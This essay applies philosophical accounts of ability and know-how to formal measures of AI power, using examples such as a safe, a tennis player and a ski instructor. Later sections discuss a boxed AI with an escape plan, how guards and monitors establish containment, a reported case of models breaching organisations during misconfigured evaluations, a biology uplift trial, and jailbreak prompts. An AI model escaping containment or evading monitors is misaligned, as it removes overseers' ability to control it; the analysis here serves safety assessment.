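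On Fara's account, a person has the ability to A in certain circumstances if and only if she has the disposition to A when, in those circumstances, she tries to A. Vihvelin's 2004 version requires the person to have some intrinsic property, such as the condition of her nerves and muscles. If she chose to act and kept this property long enough, the choice and the property together would have to be all that was needed on her side to cause the action. Both accounts deal well with masks. A gymnast on a rocking boat would fall if she tried a handstand, but she still has the disposition and therefore the ability.

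Mary and Betty are harder cases, because both seem to have working arms and therefore the disposition to succeed if they try. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it cannot be in. He says a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, and someone who cannot try likewise has no disposition to succeed when she tries. Randolph Clarke objects that salt would then stop being soluble once someone sealed it in an unbreakable container, which it surely would not.

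Vihvelin thinks the answer depends on context. If the coma has left the mechanism behind Betty's arm movements intact, we can say that she is able to raise her arm but unable to try. We can also say that she is unable to raise it, meaning that she lacks part of a larger bundle of dispositions that includes the disposition to choose for reasons. Vetter and Jaster reply that the larger bundle faces the same problem. A coma could leave intact every mechanism that leads from one mental state to another and prevent any mental state from arising. Betty would then have every disposition required for adding 279 and 315 in her head, but in a perfectly good sense she couldn't do the sum.

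Clarke also has a more general objection. Suppose something would stop a person from acting if she tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to her. She may still have the capacity to act, but whether she exercises it is not up to her, and Clarke thinks there is an ordinary sense in which she is unable to act. Whittle reached many of the same conclusions in *Dispositional Abilities* (2010) before seeing Clarke's paper. The dispositionalists can reply that they are describing a general ability, which a person keeps even when she cannot use it, but then they have not explained what she can do here and now.

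### Goals the agent could never have

Agent-relative power has the same form as these analyses. Its "if" clause is about having a goal rather than trying an action, so it most resembles Davidson's version, and it has the same defect.

In the door example, suppose two robots both know that pressing red and then blue opens the door. Under the averse robot's goal, an open door is worth less than anything else. The filtered robot's planner discards every plan that opens the door, whatever the robot's goal. Neither robot will ever open the door. To calculate agent-relative power, we replace each robot's goal with goals drawn at random, which removes the aversion but leaves the filter. If both robots are very patient and start in front of the locked door, the averse robot can get the best of four states and scores 4/5, while the filtered robot can get the best of three and scores 3/4. The averse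 robot keeps this score even if its goal can never change.

Mary could resemble either robot. If we treat her phobia as a very strong preference, the calculation replaces it along with her other preferences. With two possible outcomes, candy and no candy, she then scores 2/3. If we treat it as part of the process that leads from her preferences to her actions, the calculation keeps it and she scores 1/2. We could not tell which description is right by watching her at the bowl. Heitzig and Potham's model leaves a similar choice, because a modeller could include the phobia as a habit that persists whatever goal she pursues, or leave it out.

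A score based on what an agent would do with a goal can also be surprisingly low. In the lift with crossed wires, John goes to the basement whenever he prefers the ground floor, and vice versa. If the two floors have random rewards and he has one ride, he always gets the smaller reward, which averages 1/3. He would average 1/2 by choosing a button at random. His score correctly predicts how he would do, but telling him about the wiring would raise it to 2/3. For some outcomes, such information wouldn't help. Vetter's example is playing absent-mindedly with one's jewellery, which a person can do but not by trying, so having it as a goal would make her fail.

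### Typing a code or opening the safe

In a Markov decision process, the modeller lists the agent's actions before calculating anything. This list has the same role as the practically available actions in the act conditional analysis. The modeller therefore stipulates part of what the agent can do, as Moore's warning about an action called "dial the combination" suggests.

Suppose the safe has a keypad, and an agent that does not know the code has one attempt. As before, we average over all 10,000 codes the safe might have had. The modeller could describe the agent's actions in three ways:

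| Actions on the list | POWER | Agent-relative power |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the safe alone, type 0000, type 0001, and so on to type 9999 | 0.667 | 0.50002 |
| Leave the safe alone, type a code at random | 0.50002 | 0.50002 |
| Leave the safe alone, open the safe | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The safe and the agent are the same in every row. The first row is the earlier result, and using the agent's own planner corrects it. When the list contains "open the safe", the agent's own planner makes no difference, because the modeller has written the missing knowledge into the action. An agent that wants the safe open selects that action and succeeds without having the knowledge itself.

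Even listing "type 7291" as an action assumes that the robot can press four small keys, and a robot with poor motor control might be unable to enter any code. Listing commands to individual motors instead would bring back the prisoner's problem, since an optimal policy would find the right sequence of commands whether or not the robot could. At any level of detail, the modeller has to assume that the agent can simply perform the listed actions. These are the model's basic actions, and Kearl and Wallace's objection applies to them too, since nothing in the model explains why the agent can perform them.

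Mandelkern and colleagues can let the set of available actions change with the question, whereas a decision process normally has the same list of actions for every goal. If that list contains individual codes, POWER counts opening the safe as an option even for an agent with no idea of the code. If it contains only "type a code at random", the model omits the agent's ability to type 7291 if somebody told it to. For measuring power, it seems better to combine the detailed list with the agent's own planner, because the list includes that ability and the planner reflects the agent's ignorance of the code.

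Mary's POWER also depends on the list. It is 2/3 if the list includes "take a candy" and 1/2 if it doesn't, so whoever draws up the list answers Lehrer's question before calculating her POWER.

### Should an aversion lower the score?

An aversion should lower a score meant to predict behaviour. Mary is not going to take a candy, so a forecast that treats her like any other guest will be wrong. An aversion should also lower a score meant to measure how much control people have over their lives. Someone who cannot bring herself to leave the house has less power than her neighbours, even if she can walk as well as they can. An AI system that maximised a measure that ignored her fear would have no reason to help her overcome it.

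An estimate of the most a system could do if its goals changed should ignore the aversion. The averse robot already knows how to open the door and has the arm to do it, so changing one number in its reward function would make it open doors without teaching it anything. An engineer who relied on the lower score, which counts the aversion, would underestimate what the robot could do. The estimate should also ignore a removable filter, although agent-relative power is calculated with the filter in place.

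Much therefore depends on how firmly the aversion is fixed. In notes published after his death, David Lewis proposed that a person is able to do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is something that would still prevent her if things were a little different. Kearl and Wallace object that this account also takes basic actions for granted, but Lewis's idea of an obstacle is still useful for measurement. Mary's phobia, unlike a slight preference for chocolate, is an obstacle because she would still have it if she were hungrier or her host were more persuasive. Lewis thought that a preference against doing something is an obstacle when the case against it is overwhelming, but not when the reasons are finely balanced.

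Someone has to decide which changes count as small. A year of therapy for Mary presumably doesn't count, but a new goal might count for a robot whose developers can rewrite its reward function in an afternoon. The averse robot scores 4/5 if the permitted changes include a new reward function, and 3/4 if its refusal to open the door must stay fixed.

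## A tennis player without a racquet: general ability and present opportunity

Suppose a trained tennis player stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, while an equally good player is miles from any court and has no racquet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to introduce two kinds of ability. Both players have the general ability to serve, a competence that an agent keeps even without the opportunity or equipment to use it. Only the player on the court also has the specific ability, which means being in a position to serve here and now.

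Alfred Mele writes that he is able to golf, although he hasn't for years, but that he is not able to golf just now, because he is in his office, which is too small to hold a golf course. The two claims must be compatible, or we could not distinguish Mele from someone who never learned to play.

*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) traces the distinction to Austin, who noticed that "can" sometimes means only that a person has the ability, sometimes only that he has the chance, and sometimes both. Kittle points out that "able" works the same way. For example, a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if he could never fill in the form correctly. POWER, empowerment and the count of reachable states come closest to this chance-only sense, because they describe what a situation allows whether or not the agent could use it.

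The distinction also lets defenders of the conditional analysis reply to Austin's missed putt. They can say that their analysis concerns specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that occasion, and that he kept his general ability to hole short putts. This reply doesn't help with Mary, who passes the conditional test but cannot take the candy here and now.

### Broken legs and missing bicycles

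Kadri Vihvelin draws a slightly different distinction, which Franklin's review of her book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* (2013) illustrates with two cyclists. One has broken both legs. He still has the skill, but he has lost what Vihvelin calls the narrow ability to ride, which requires the skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it. The other is healthy but has no bicycle within hundreds of miles. She has the narrow ability but not the wide ability, which also requires the means and the opportunity.

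Given the laws of nature, narrow ability depends only on a person's own make-up, so an exact duplicate of the healthy cyclist would have it anywhere. General ability is similar but not identical. On Vihvelin's view, a cyclist who can't ride this month because of a broken leg may still have the general ability to ride, since she has the narrow ability at most other times.

### One song or any music

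An ability can also be general in the sense that an agent can use it in a wide range of conditions. Kittle imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, and Margot, who also needs music but can use any. If no music is playing, both lack the opportunity but keep their general ability, so the difference between them must lie within general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Margot's ability more global and Marvin's more local.

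Kittle concludes that "memorise a pack of cards" picks out a useful ability only once someone states the conditions for testing it. We can't just appeal to normal conditions, because memory competitions usually take place in near silence, where Marvin and Margot would both fail. Once we have stated the conditions, an opportunity is any actual situation that matches them. A nervous learner who can drive only on wide, straight, empty roads in good weather has an opportunity on a fine Sunday with no traffic, and could help a friend move some boxes by car, unlike someone who has never sat in one.

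An agent with a global ability always has some more local one, because we can narrow the conditions to those where it succeeds. But it may lack a particular local ability. In Whittle's example, Sally is an excellent singer who freezes in front of her aunt. Success under narrow conditions also doesn't show that an agent would succeed under wider ones. Kittle accepts that a mediocre tennis player has the ability to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. This is harmless as long as the claim states those conditions.

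### Which kind of ability comes first

Philosophers disagree about how general and specific ability are related. Kittle treats a specific ability as a general ability together with an opportunity to exercise it. John Maier starts from specific ability instead. Maier (2013), in *The Agentive Modalities*, takes the notion of an option from decision theory and uses it as a basic term that he does not define further. Maier (2018), in *Ability, modality, and genericity*, then gives "able" two senses:

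specific: A is an option for S;

general: generally, A is an option for S.

"Generally" works here as it does in "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't. Maier's options differ from feasible options because he doesn't require agents to know what their options are.

Schwarz, in *General ability as generic ability?*, objects to deriving general ability in this way. A pianist in a cell without a piano can still play in the general sense, and she still could if pianos were so rare that she hardly ever had one. Suppose she is near a piano 2% of the time and always plays well when she tries. Her success rate averaged over all her situations is 2%, and it would fall if she sold her piano, even though she would be no worse at playing.

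Mandelkern and colleagues, who also derive general ability from specific ability, reply that the relevant situations are those where the external requirements are met. They compare "George makes great ratatouille", which seems to take the ingredients and the stove for granted. Schwarz objects that this sentence is true if the ratatouille George makes is usually great, even if he has everything he needs most evenings and rarely makes it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that "generally" can select situations with the right equipment while holding the person's internal state fixed.

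The obvious way to fix a measure of power is to average only over situations in which the pianist has a piano. This gives the right answer, but the modeller then has to say what counts as an opportunity, as one must on Kittle's account. Kittle also requires success in a suitable proportion of the relevant situations, and he admits that it is unclear what a proportion means when there are infinitely many situations.

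Schwarz also observes that "feasible" normally expresses specific ability. It isn't feasible for the pianist to play in her cell, however good she is. Feasible options, in the sense used to measure power, similarly depend on both the agent's present situation and its competence.

### A racquet or a course of lessons

To see how skill and opportunity affect the measures, suppose the only two possible outcomes are that the player lands a serve this afternoon or that she doesn't. A trained player with a racquet on a court lands 90% of her serves, and an untrained one lands 6%. Each has time for one serve, and neither can land it without a racquet and a court. As with the safe, each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, so a player who succeeds with probability p when she tries has a value of 1/2 + p/6.

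| | Racquet and court | No racquet, no court |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | General and specific ability. POWER 0.667, agent-relative power 0.65 | General ability only. POWER 0.5, agent-relative power 0.5 |
| Untrained | Opportunity only. POWER 0.667, agent-relative power 0.51 | Neither. POWER 0.5, agent-relative power 0.5 |

POWER is the same for both players in each column because it assumes the best possible sequence of muscle movements, which we can suppose would land the serve every time. Any measure defined only on states of the world gives the same number to two players in the same state. The next table shows what happens to each measure when an untrained player first gets a racquet and a court, and then takes lessons.

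| Measure | She gets a racquet and a court | She then takes lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 1 to 2 | Stays at 2 |
| POWER | 0.5 to 0.667 | Stays at 0.667 |
| Empowerment | 0 to 1 bit | Stays at 1 bit |
| Agent-relative power | 0.5 to 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.65 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2 | 0 to 0.005 bits | 0.005 to 0.86 bits |

The first three measures reflect only changes in the player's opportunity, as does the ideal penalty in attainable utility preservation, which compares optimal values. Agent-relative power and Heitzig and Potham's measure reflect changes in both her ability and her opportunity, as long as the model of the player reproduces her success rates.

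A modeller could make POWER respond to lessons by including the player's training in the state, listing "serve" as a single action, and letting its chance of success depend on the training. POWER would then match the agent-relative figures. But a rise to 0.65 could come from lessons or from a racquet, and a reader could not tell which from the number alone. Injuries raise the same problem. If the state includes a cyclist's legs, breaking them can lower her score by exactly as much as taking away her bicycle.

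There is also no unique way to divide the credit between the lessons and the racquet. If the untrained player has lessons before she gets a racquet, the lessons add nothing to her agent-relative power and the racquet then adds 0.15. If she gets the racquet first, it adds 0.01 and the lessons then add 0.14. Averaging the two orders credits the lessons with 0.07 and the racquet with 0.08, but she doesn't gain either amount at any step.

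It is more informative to calculate agent-relative power twice, once in the player's actual situation and once with a racquet supplied. Without a racquet, the trained player scores 0.50 and 0.65, and the untrained player scores 0.50 and 0.51. With a racquet, both scores are 0.65 for the trained player and 0.51 for the untrained player. The two scores together therefore distinguish all four cases in the first table. The second score is meaningful only if the modeller states which equipment and conditions to supply, as the example of Marvin and his song shows.

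### A boxed agent with a plan

An agent may be able to create an opportunity it lacks. The player without a racquet could buy one and drive to a court, so she can serve if she has until tomorrow. In the discussion after Turner's talk on power, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, raised the same issue about an AI "in a box". Its developers have cut it off from the outside world, so it seems to gain power when it gets out. Miles asked whether, if it can already think of a good plan for getting out, it in a sense has that power now.

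Turner called this "the big issue" with thinking about power as optimal value, and that view does imply that the AI already has the power. Suppose an AI outside the box can settle in any of nine states or go back inside. If it is very patient and the rewards are random as before, its POWER outside is 0.909, like the prisoner's. If it has a plan that is certain to work, its POWER inside is also 0.909, because the best policy for each goal can begin with the plan. If the plan works half the time and failure leaves it in the box for good, its POWER inside is 0.705, the average of its POWER after success (0.909) and after failure (0.5).

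Turner explained this by conservation of expected evidence, the principle that an agent with consistent beliefs cannot expect new evidence to move those beliefs in a particular direction. A simpler explanation also applies to a very patient agent, which can already achieve whatever it could achieve after some action, because it can start by taking that action. Its POWER may rise through luck but cannot be expected to rise on average, so for such an agent, seeking power amounts to not losing it.

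The case for the opposite answer is that the AI has only the ability to acquire other abilities. A healthy adult who has never held a racquet could learn to serve well in a year, but we would not ordinarily say that she can serve well. Adding a deadline removes part of the disagreement, since "she can serve well by next summer" may be true while "she can serve well this afternoon" is false. POWER handles deadlines only through the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.9, a plan that is certain to work but takes ten extra steps gives the boxed AI a POWER of 0.64, compared with 0.909 outside the box. A list of feasible options would need an explicit deadline for each outcome.

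Reliability also limits what the AI can do from inside the box. If its plan for getting out works 92% of the time and, once outside, it would achieve some further result 92% of the time, its chance of doing both is only about 85%. By a 90% standard, the further result is not feasible from inside the box, just as making ten putts in a row is not feasible for the golfer.

Agent-relative power depends on whether the AI would find the plan. If its planning algorithm would produce a reliable plan whenever a goal required one, the AI has the power even before it thinks of the plan. If escaping is too hard for it, or it wrongly believes so and would never try, its power rises when someone lets it out. Turner said that it would see itself as having much more power only then.

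For an engineer asking how dangerous a boxed system is, it seems right to count a reliable escape plan as power the system already has. Whether the system has escaped yet still matters for deciding what to do, because the engineer may be able to block the exit before the system uses it.

### What a claim of containment asserts

To call a system contained is to say that it is unable to get out. Shanxia Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, studies claims of inability using Pauly's coalition logic, which describes what groups can guarantee. (This is a different Wang from the one who wrote about knowing how.) A group is unable to ensure a result if, whatever its members jointly choose, the others can respond in a way that prevents it.

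Even so, the others may be unable to prevent it. Wang proves this with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The first player cannot ensure that the coins match, because the second might show the opposite side, and the second cannot ensure that they differ, because the first might show the same side. The same holds for a box with two exits and a guard who can watch only one. If the AI and the guard choose at the same moment, the AI cannot ensure that it escapes, and the guard cannot ensure that it stays.

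If the guard chooses at random, the AI escapes half the time. With 1,000 exits it escapes 99.9% of the time, but it is still "unable to ensure" escape, because the guard might be watching the exit the AI picks. Requiring a guarantee was too strict a test of the golfer's ability to hole a putt, and for the same reason, the lack of a guarantee is too weak a test of containment. Wang warns against treating inability as a complete safety guarantee, since harm may still occur under some combinations of choices.

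A stronger claim is that the guards can ensure the AI stays inside. This implies that the AI is unable to ensure escape, because otherwise the two sides could make choices that together guaranteed both an escape and no escape. It doesn't imply that the guards know which choice to make, or that they will make it. The strongest claim is that no combination of choices by anyone, including the guards, leads to an escape. In Wang's logic, this is equivalent to all the agents together being unable to bring one about.

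Containing each of several systems separately may not be enough. Wang describes two agents who get a result only if both choose the same particular action, so they can ensure it together but neither can alone. If a group cannot ensure something, however, none of its members can either. Similarly, an agent that cannot ensure an easier goal cannot ensure a harder version of it. An AI that cannot ensure that at least one message leaves the box cannot ensure that one reaches a particular person, but the reverse does not follow. A useful claim of containment therefore covers the largest group that might cooperate and the least demanding version of the harm.

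A monitor that switches an AI off before it can start to escape is a difficult case for Vihvelin's account of wide ability. On her definition, something is an obstacle to an action only if an agent that tried the action with that thing present would fail. There is no possible situation in which the AI tries to escape while the monitor is working, so the monitor is not an obstacle. An AI with the narrow ability to escape and nothing else in its way would therefore have the wide ability too. Vihvelin uses this reasoning about a person whose choices a hidden device would prevent. Franklin objects that anything that makes trying impossible seems to be the clearest kind of obstacle. His objection seems right for containment, since a monitor that never failed would keep the AI inside.

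Boxes and monitors usually remove a system's opportunity to do something without changing its general ability, so a mistake in setting them up can restore the specific ability at once. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which left open an opportunity the testers had meant to exclude. The opposite problem arises when a system stays in its box only because it lacks the skill to leave, since the box may not contain it once it learns how.

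Wang's logic doesn't represent learning, and it covers only one round of choices. An AI with a perfect ten-step plan for getting out is unable to get out in this sense, because it can't do so in its next move.

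## A retired ski instructor: knowing how without being able

A ski instructor has ruined both knees and will never ski again. She still teaches, and her pupils learn quickly because she can tell each of them exactly what to do. Most people would say she knows how to ski but can't. A measure of power based on what she could do herself leaves out this knowledge, although she uses it to teach her pupils to do things they couldn't do before.

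### Two views of knowing how

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the contrast between knowing how and knowing that famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On the usual reading, he held that knowing how to do something is an ability made up of many dispositions to act well. In a passage that Snowdon quotes, Ryle writes that when we call people shrewd or silly, we ascribe to them an ability or inability, not knowledge or ignorance of some truth.

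Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. People can consider a truth intelligently or stupidly. If acting intelligently always required considering some truth first, then considering that truth intelligently would require considering another one beforehand, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a reply from Carl Ginet, who pointed out that people use knowledge without stopping to consider it. Someone who turns a doorknob and pushes is using their knowledge that the door opens that way, even if they are thinking about something else.

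Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. In its simplest form, their view is that

S knows how to A if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to A.

This has the same structure as the stricter kind of knowledge in the safe example, where there had to be a particular code that the agent knew would work. Part of the argument is that "she knows how to ski" is grammatically similar to "she knows where to find a newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper means knowing a fact, such as that the station sells them.

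One objection is that a swimming teacher could point to a swimmer and correctly tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil would then know that this is a way to swim, but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that to know how to swim, the pupil must also think of that way of swimming in terms suited to doing it, which they call knowing it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it assumes the know-how it is meant to explain. Carlotta Pavese tries to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the machine can execute. A practical representation of swimming would break it down into movements the swimmer can already make. Moore set a similar requirement for the instructions for opening the safe.

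### Does knowing how imply being able?

If knowing how to do something is simply the ability to do it, then everyone who knows how to do it is able to, and everyone who is able to do it knows how. These two claims need separate tests because a case that refutes one may not refute the other.

The retired instructor is evidence against the claim that know-how implies ability. Other examples involve injured pianists, or a figure skater who knows how to do a jump she cannot do. Bengson and Moffett (2007) use the quintuple salchow, a jump with five turns in the air. They think some know-how does imply ability. For example, someone who knows how to add can add.

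A tennis player without a racquet keeps the general ability to play because she lacks only equipment. The instructor has lost part of what skiing requires of her own body, so it is less clear that she keeps the general ability to ski. Katherine Hawley's more flexible proposal is that knowing how to do something means that one would succeed if one tried in suitable circumstances. The instructor would succeed with sound knees, so on this view she knows how to ski. *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success* (Ludușan 2020) defends the proposal against Bengson and Moffett's objections.

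It is hard to say which circumstances are suitable. Normal health is too narrow a standard. *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* (Boylan, 2024) describes a gymnast who invented a new somersault while taking an experimental drug that made her stronger, then stopped taking it for her health. In her normal state she can't do the somersault, but she still knows how to do it and could teach it to someone taking the drug. Allowing any change would be too generous, because most people would ski well after enough lessons but don't know how to ski now.

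Boylan's own solution is that "knows how" has two readings. Suppose a stranger asks you at midnight where to buy a newspaper, and every shop you know of is shut. You could truthfully say that you don't know, because the shops are shut. You could also truthfully say that you do know, but that unfortunately they are shut. The "don't know" answer takes all the actual facts into account, while the "do know" answer sets aside the time of night and keeps your knowledge of the shops. Boylan calls these the indicative and subjunctive readings. For skiing they become

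indicative: for some B, she knows that she can ski by doing B;

subjunctive: for some B, she knows that she could ski by doing B, if certain facts about her body or surroundings were different.

The retired instructor knows how to ski only on the subjunctive reading. Each reading implies an ability, but on the subjunctive one she may no longer have it.

Boylan supports the indicative reading with the example of Alice, a ski instructor who teaches perfectly but has never been able to ski. While we watch her fall repeatedly as she tries to follow her own advice, it sounds faintly ridiculous to say that she knows how to ski. He also imagines that the pianist Rachmaninov has permanently damaged a finger and, after months of practice, works out how to play his concerto without it. We could say that he has relearned how to play it, which would be incoherent if he had known how in every sense all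 along.

The subjunctive reading requires a boundary between what people know and what their bodies can do. The retired instructor's knees clearly belong on the bodily side. Alice is harder to classify, because it isn't obvious whether someone who has never learned to balance on skis lacks knowledge or something else. Boylan adds a third instructor, Billie, whose build is so unusual that she would fall even if she followed her own excellent advice exactly. He says Billie knows how one skis but does not know how to ski. That description also seems the best one for a language model that gives correct instructions for laboratory work, since it has no hands whose condition we could ignore.

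### Does being able imply knowing how?

The case of Irina, a novice skater, is a counterexample to the converse claim that being able to do something implies knowing how to do it. Irina is wrong about which movements make up a Salchow, but she also has a neurological abnormality, unknown to her, that alters both her movements and her sense of them. The mistake and the abnormality cancel out, so whenever she tries to do a Salchow, she does one. *One More Twist* (2019) recounts that when Bengson and colleagues surveyed people about this case, the vast majority said that Irina is able to do the jump but does not know how to do it.

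*One More Twist* questions how much the case proves, partly because the description is unclear about whether Irina is aware of her ability. If she had watched films of herself and seen that her attempts always work, she would at least know that trying in her usual way is a reliable method.

In a simpler example from Hawley, a woman smokes to annoy a man named Joe, who doesn't mind smoke but hates the way she taps the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. She succeeds whenever she tries, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone in the debate accepts that ability is not enough for know-how. Many now equate know-how with the ability to do something intentionally. The woman lacks that ability because she is wrong about what annoys Joe.

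A measure of power should count Irina's Salchow as a feasible option, since she would reliably do one if she tried. But her mistake removes other options. If she wanted to make the movements that she wrongly believes are a Salchow, she would presumably do a Salchow instead, much as John reached the wrong floor in the lift with crossed wires. An average over many goals would include that failure, but it would not show how fragile her success is. If a doctor cured her abnormality, she could no longer do the jump until she learned the right movements.

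### Skill as knowledge and skill as control

Pavese and Bob Beddor hold that skill is a kind of knowledge. Cases like Hawley's smoker support their view that people act intentionally partly because they know which means will achieve their ends. If skilled people show their skill by acting intentionally, skill seems to require this knowledge.

Ellen Fridland sees skill as control, including control of fine movements, and argues that Stanley and Williamson's account has no room for motor control. A good skier who hits a patch of ice shifts her weight at once, and it is hard to identify a fact she knows that explains exactly how far. Some defenders of the knowledge view reply that the brain's instructions to the muscles also represent ways of acting, though without using concepts. That reply is plausible, but it stretches "knowledge" to cover things nobody could write down. Knowledge can also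 depend on skill. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) gives the example of a baseball fielder who knows where a ball will land through his skill at fielding.

To measure power, we need to know how much of a skill one agent can pass to another by telling. Fridland's view implies that words leave out the control that comes with practice. Pavese's view also allows that words may not be enough, because a learner may need a long time to acquire a practical representation. On both views, a complete and accurate manual could leave its reader unable to do the task.

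### Whose abilities count

If an agent knows how to do something but cannot do it itself, that know-how gives it options only through tools, helpers or pupils. Suppose the retired instructor is in a mountain hut with a pupil, and the only way to get a message to the valley tonight is for the pupil to ski down with it. The pupil would succeed 6% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the instructor's directions. The scores use the same formula as the tennis serve, 1/2 + p/6, where p is the chance of success.

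| Whose goal, and with what help | Chance of success | Agent-relative power |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor's, with no pupil | 0 | 0.50 |
| The pupil's, with no instructor | 6% | 0.51 |
| The instructor's, with a pupil who always agrees to go | 90% | 0.65 |
| The instructor's, with a pupil who agrees half the time | 45% | 0.575 |
| The pupil's, with an instructor who always helps | 90% | 0.65 |

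The instructor's score depends on the pupil's willingness as well as her own knowledge. Each can score 0.65 if the other cooperates, but adding the two gains together would be wrong because there is only one descent. If they disagree about whether the message should arrive, at most one of them will get the result they want.

The same distinction applies to AI models. A model may be unable to create working malware by itself, while inexperienced programmers may be able to create it with the model's help. A model may also be capable of something that its users don't know how to get it to do. Someone worried about misuse needs to know what users can do with the model. For a system acting on its own, the relevant abilities include those of any people it could persuade or pay to help it. To find out how much power people have kept for themselves, we would have to test them both with and without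 the model, since someone who can do a task only with its help loses that ability if the model's owner withdraws it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far language models' knowledge of biology turns into ability when beginners use it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training, a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models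 ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

The main test was whether participants could complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks. It suggests that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than double the success rate.

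The models seem to have helped more with getting started than with finishing. The language-model group had a higher success rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, the rates were 68.8% and 55.3%, and the language-model group succeeded about six days sooner.

Access to the models would leave the participants' POWER unchanged, as lessons did for the tennis player. For a participant picked at random, with the same random rewards as before, agent-relative power was about 0.509 with language models and 0.511 without. These figures don't show how participants differed. A completion rate of 5% could mean that everyone had a small chance, or that a few people were almost certain to succeed and the rest had no chance. Anyone worried about a single capable person would need to know which of these was true.

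In the DNA task, the models were unreliable instructors that often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so the novices' lack of manual skill is too simple an explanation. Some novices may also have asked for help poorly. Forty percent of those with language models never uploaded a picture of their work, although people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey techniques better than text. This result could fit Fridland's view, but it could also fit Pavese's, since people may acquire practical representations by watching and practising.

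The null result is also weak evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also made some things easier than they would be outside it, because the laboratory was already set up and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

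The trial also can't provide a figure for later models, which would need trials of their own. Participants did most of their work with models available in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Later models might do better simply by getting the DNA sequences right. They might also direct automated laboratory equipment, and then a test of what novices can do by hand would no longer measure the relevant ability.

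## A language model under test: measuring what a system can do

Agent-relative power depends on how often an agent would succeed if it tried. The examples so far supplied that information. The prisoner can check 1,000 sequences, and the trained tennis player lands 90% of her serves. Nobody can look up such a figure for a large language model, and its developers cannot tell by inspecting the billions of numbers they adjusted during training whether it could, say, break into a company's network. They have to give it tasks and draw conclusions from the results, even though the model may succeed by luck or fail only because someone worded the task badly.

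Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set out what tests of a model's capabilities should establish. They start from the conditional analysis, which holds that an agent can do something if it would do it when it tried, and adapt it to systems that may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense.

### Where the model ends

The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary. Other software splits the user's text into tokens and uses the scores to pick the next token. A company may also add hidden instructions, tools and filters. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone examines a vase. They regard this as a convention. It makes sense to count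 an addition as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and a sufficiently complex system built around a model counts as a new model.

The wording of the question is a background condition too. A tester can present the problem of adding 23 and 34 as "What is 23 + 34?" or in many other ways, and a model may get some versions right and others wrong. The tester must also decide what counts as success. This is easy for addition, but Harding and Sharadin doubt that people could agree in advance on a scoring rule for an ability such as writing beautiful poetry.

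### Luck, bad lighting and memorised answers

Their account has to meet three requirements: reliability, a distinction between competence and performance, and the exclusion of coincidental success. They illustrate these with the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

One correct verdict on one vase proves little, so the evidence should get stronger the more reliably he succeeds. To show what happens without this requirement, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token equally likely. Like Schwarz's program that returns random text, it could by luck give any answer that a language model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^47. Harding and Sharadin hold that UNIFORM has very few abilities.

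Kevin may also fail because he is distracted or the room is dark. His performance then suffers, but his underlying competence stays the same. Language models' performance is very sensitive to the conditions of a test. They often do better if the prompt includes a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or gets them to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Changing how the software splits text into tokens can also help, and "jailbreak" prompts can produce answers that a model's safety training normally suppresses. An account of ability must therefore allow for abilities that a particular test doesn't bring out.

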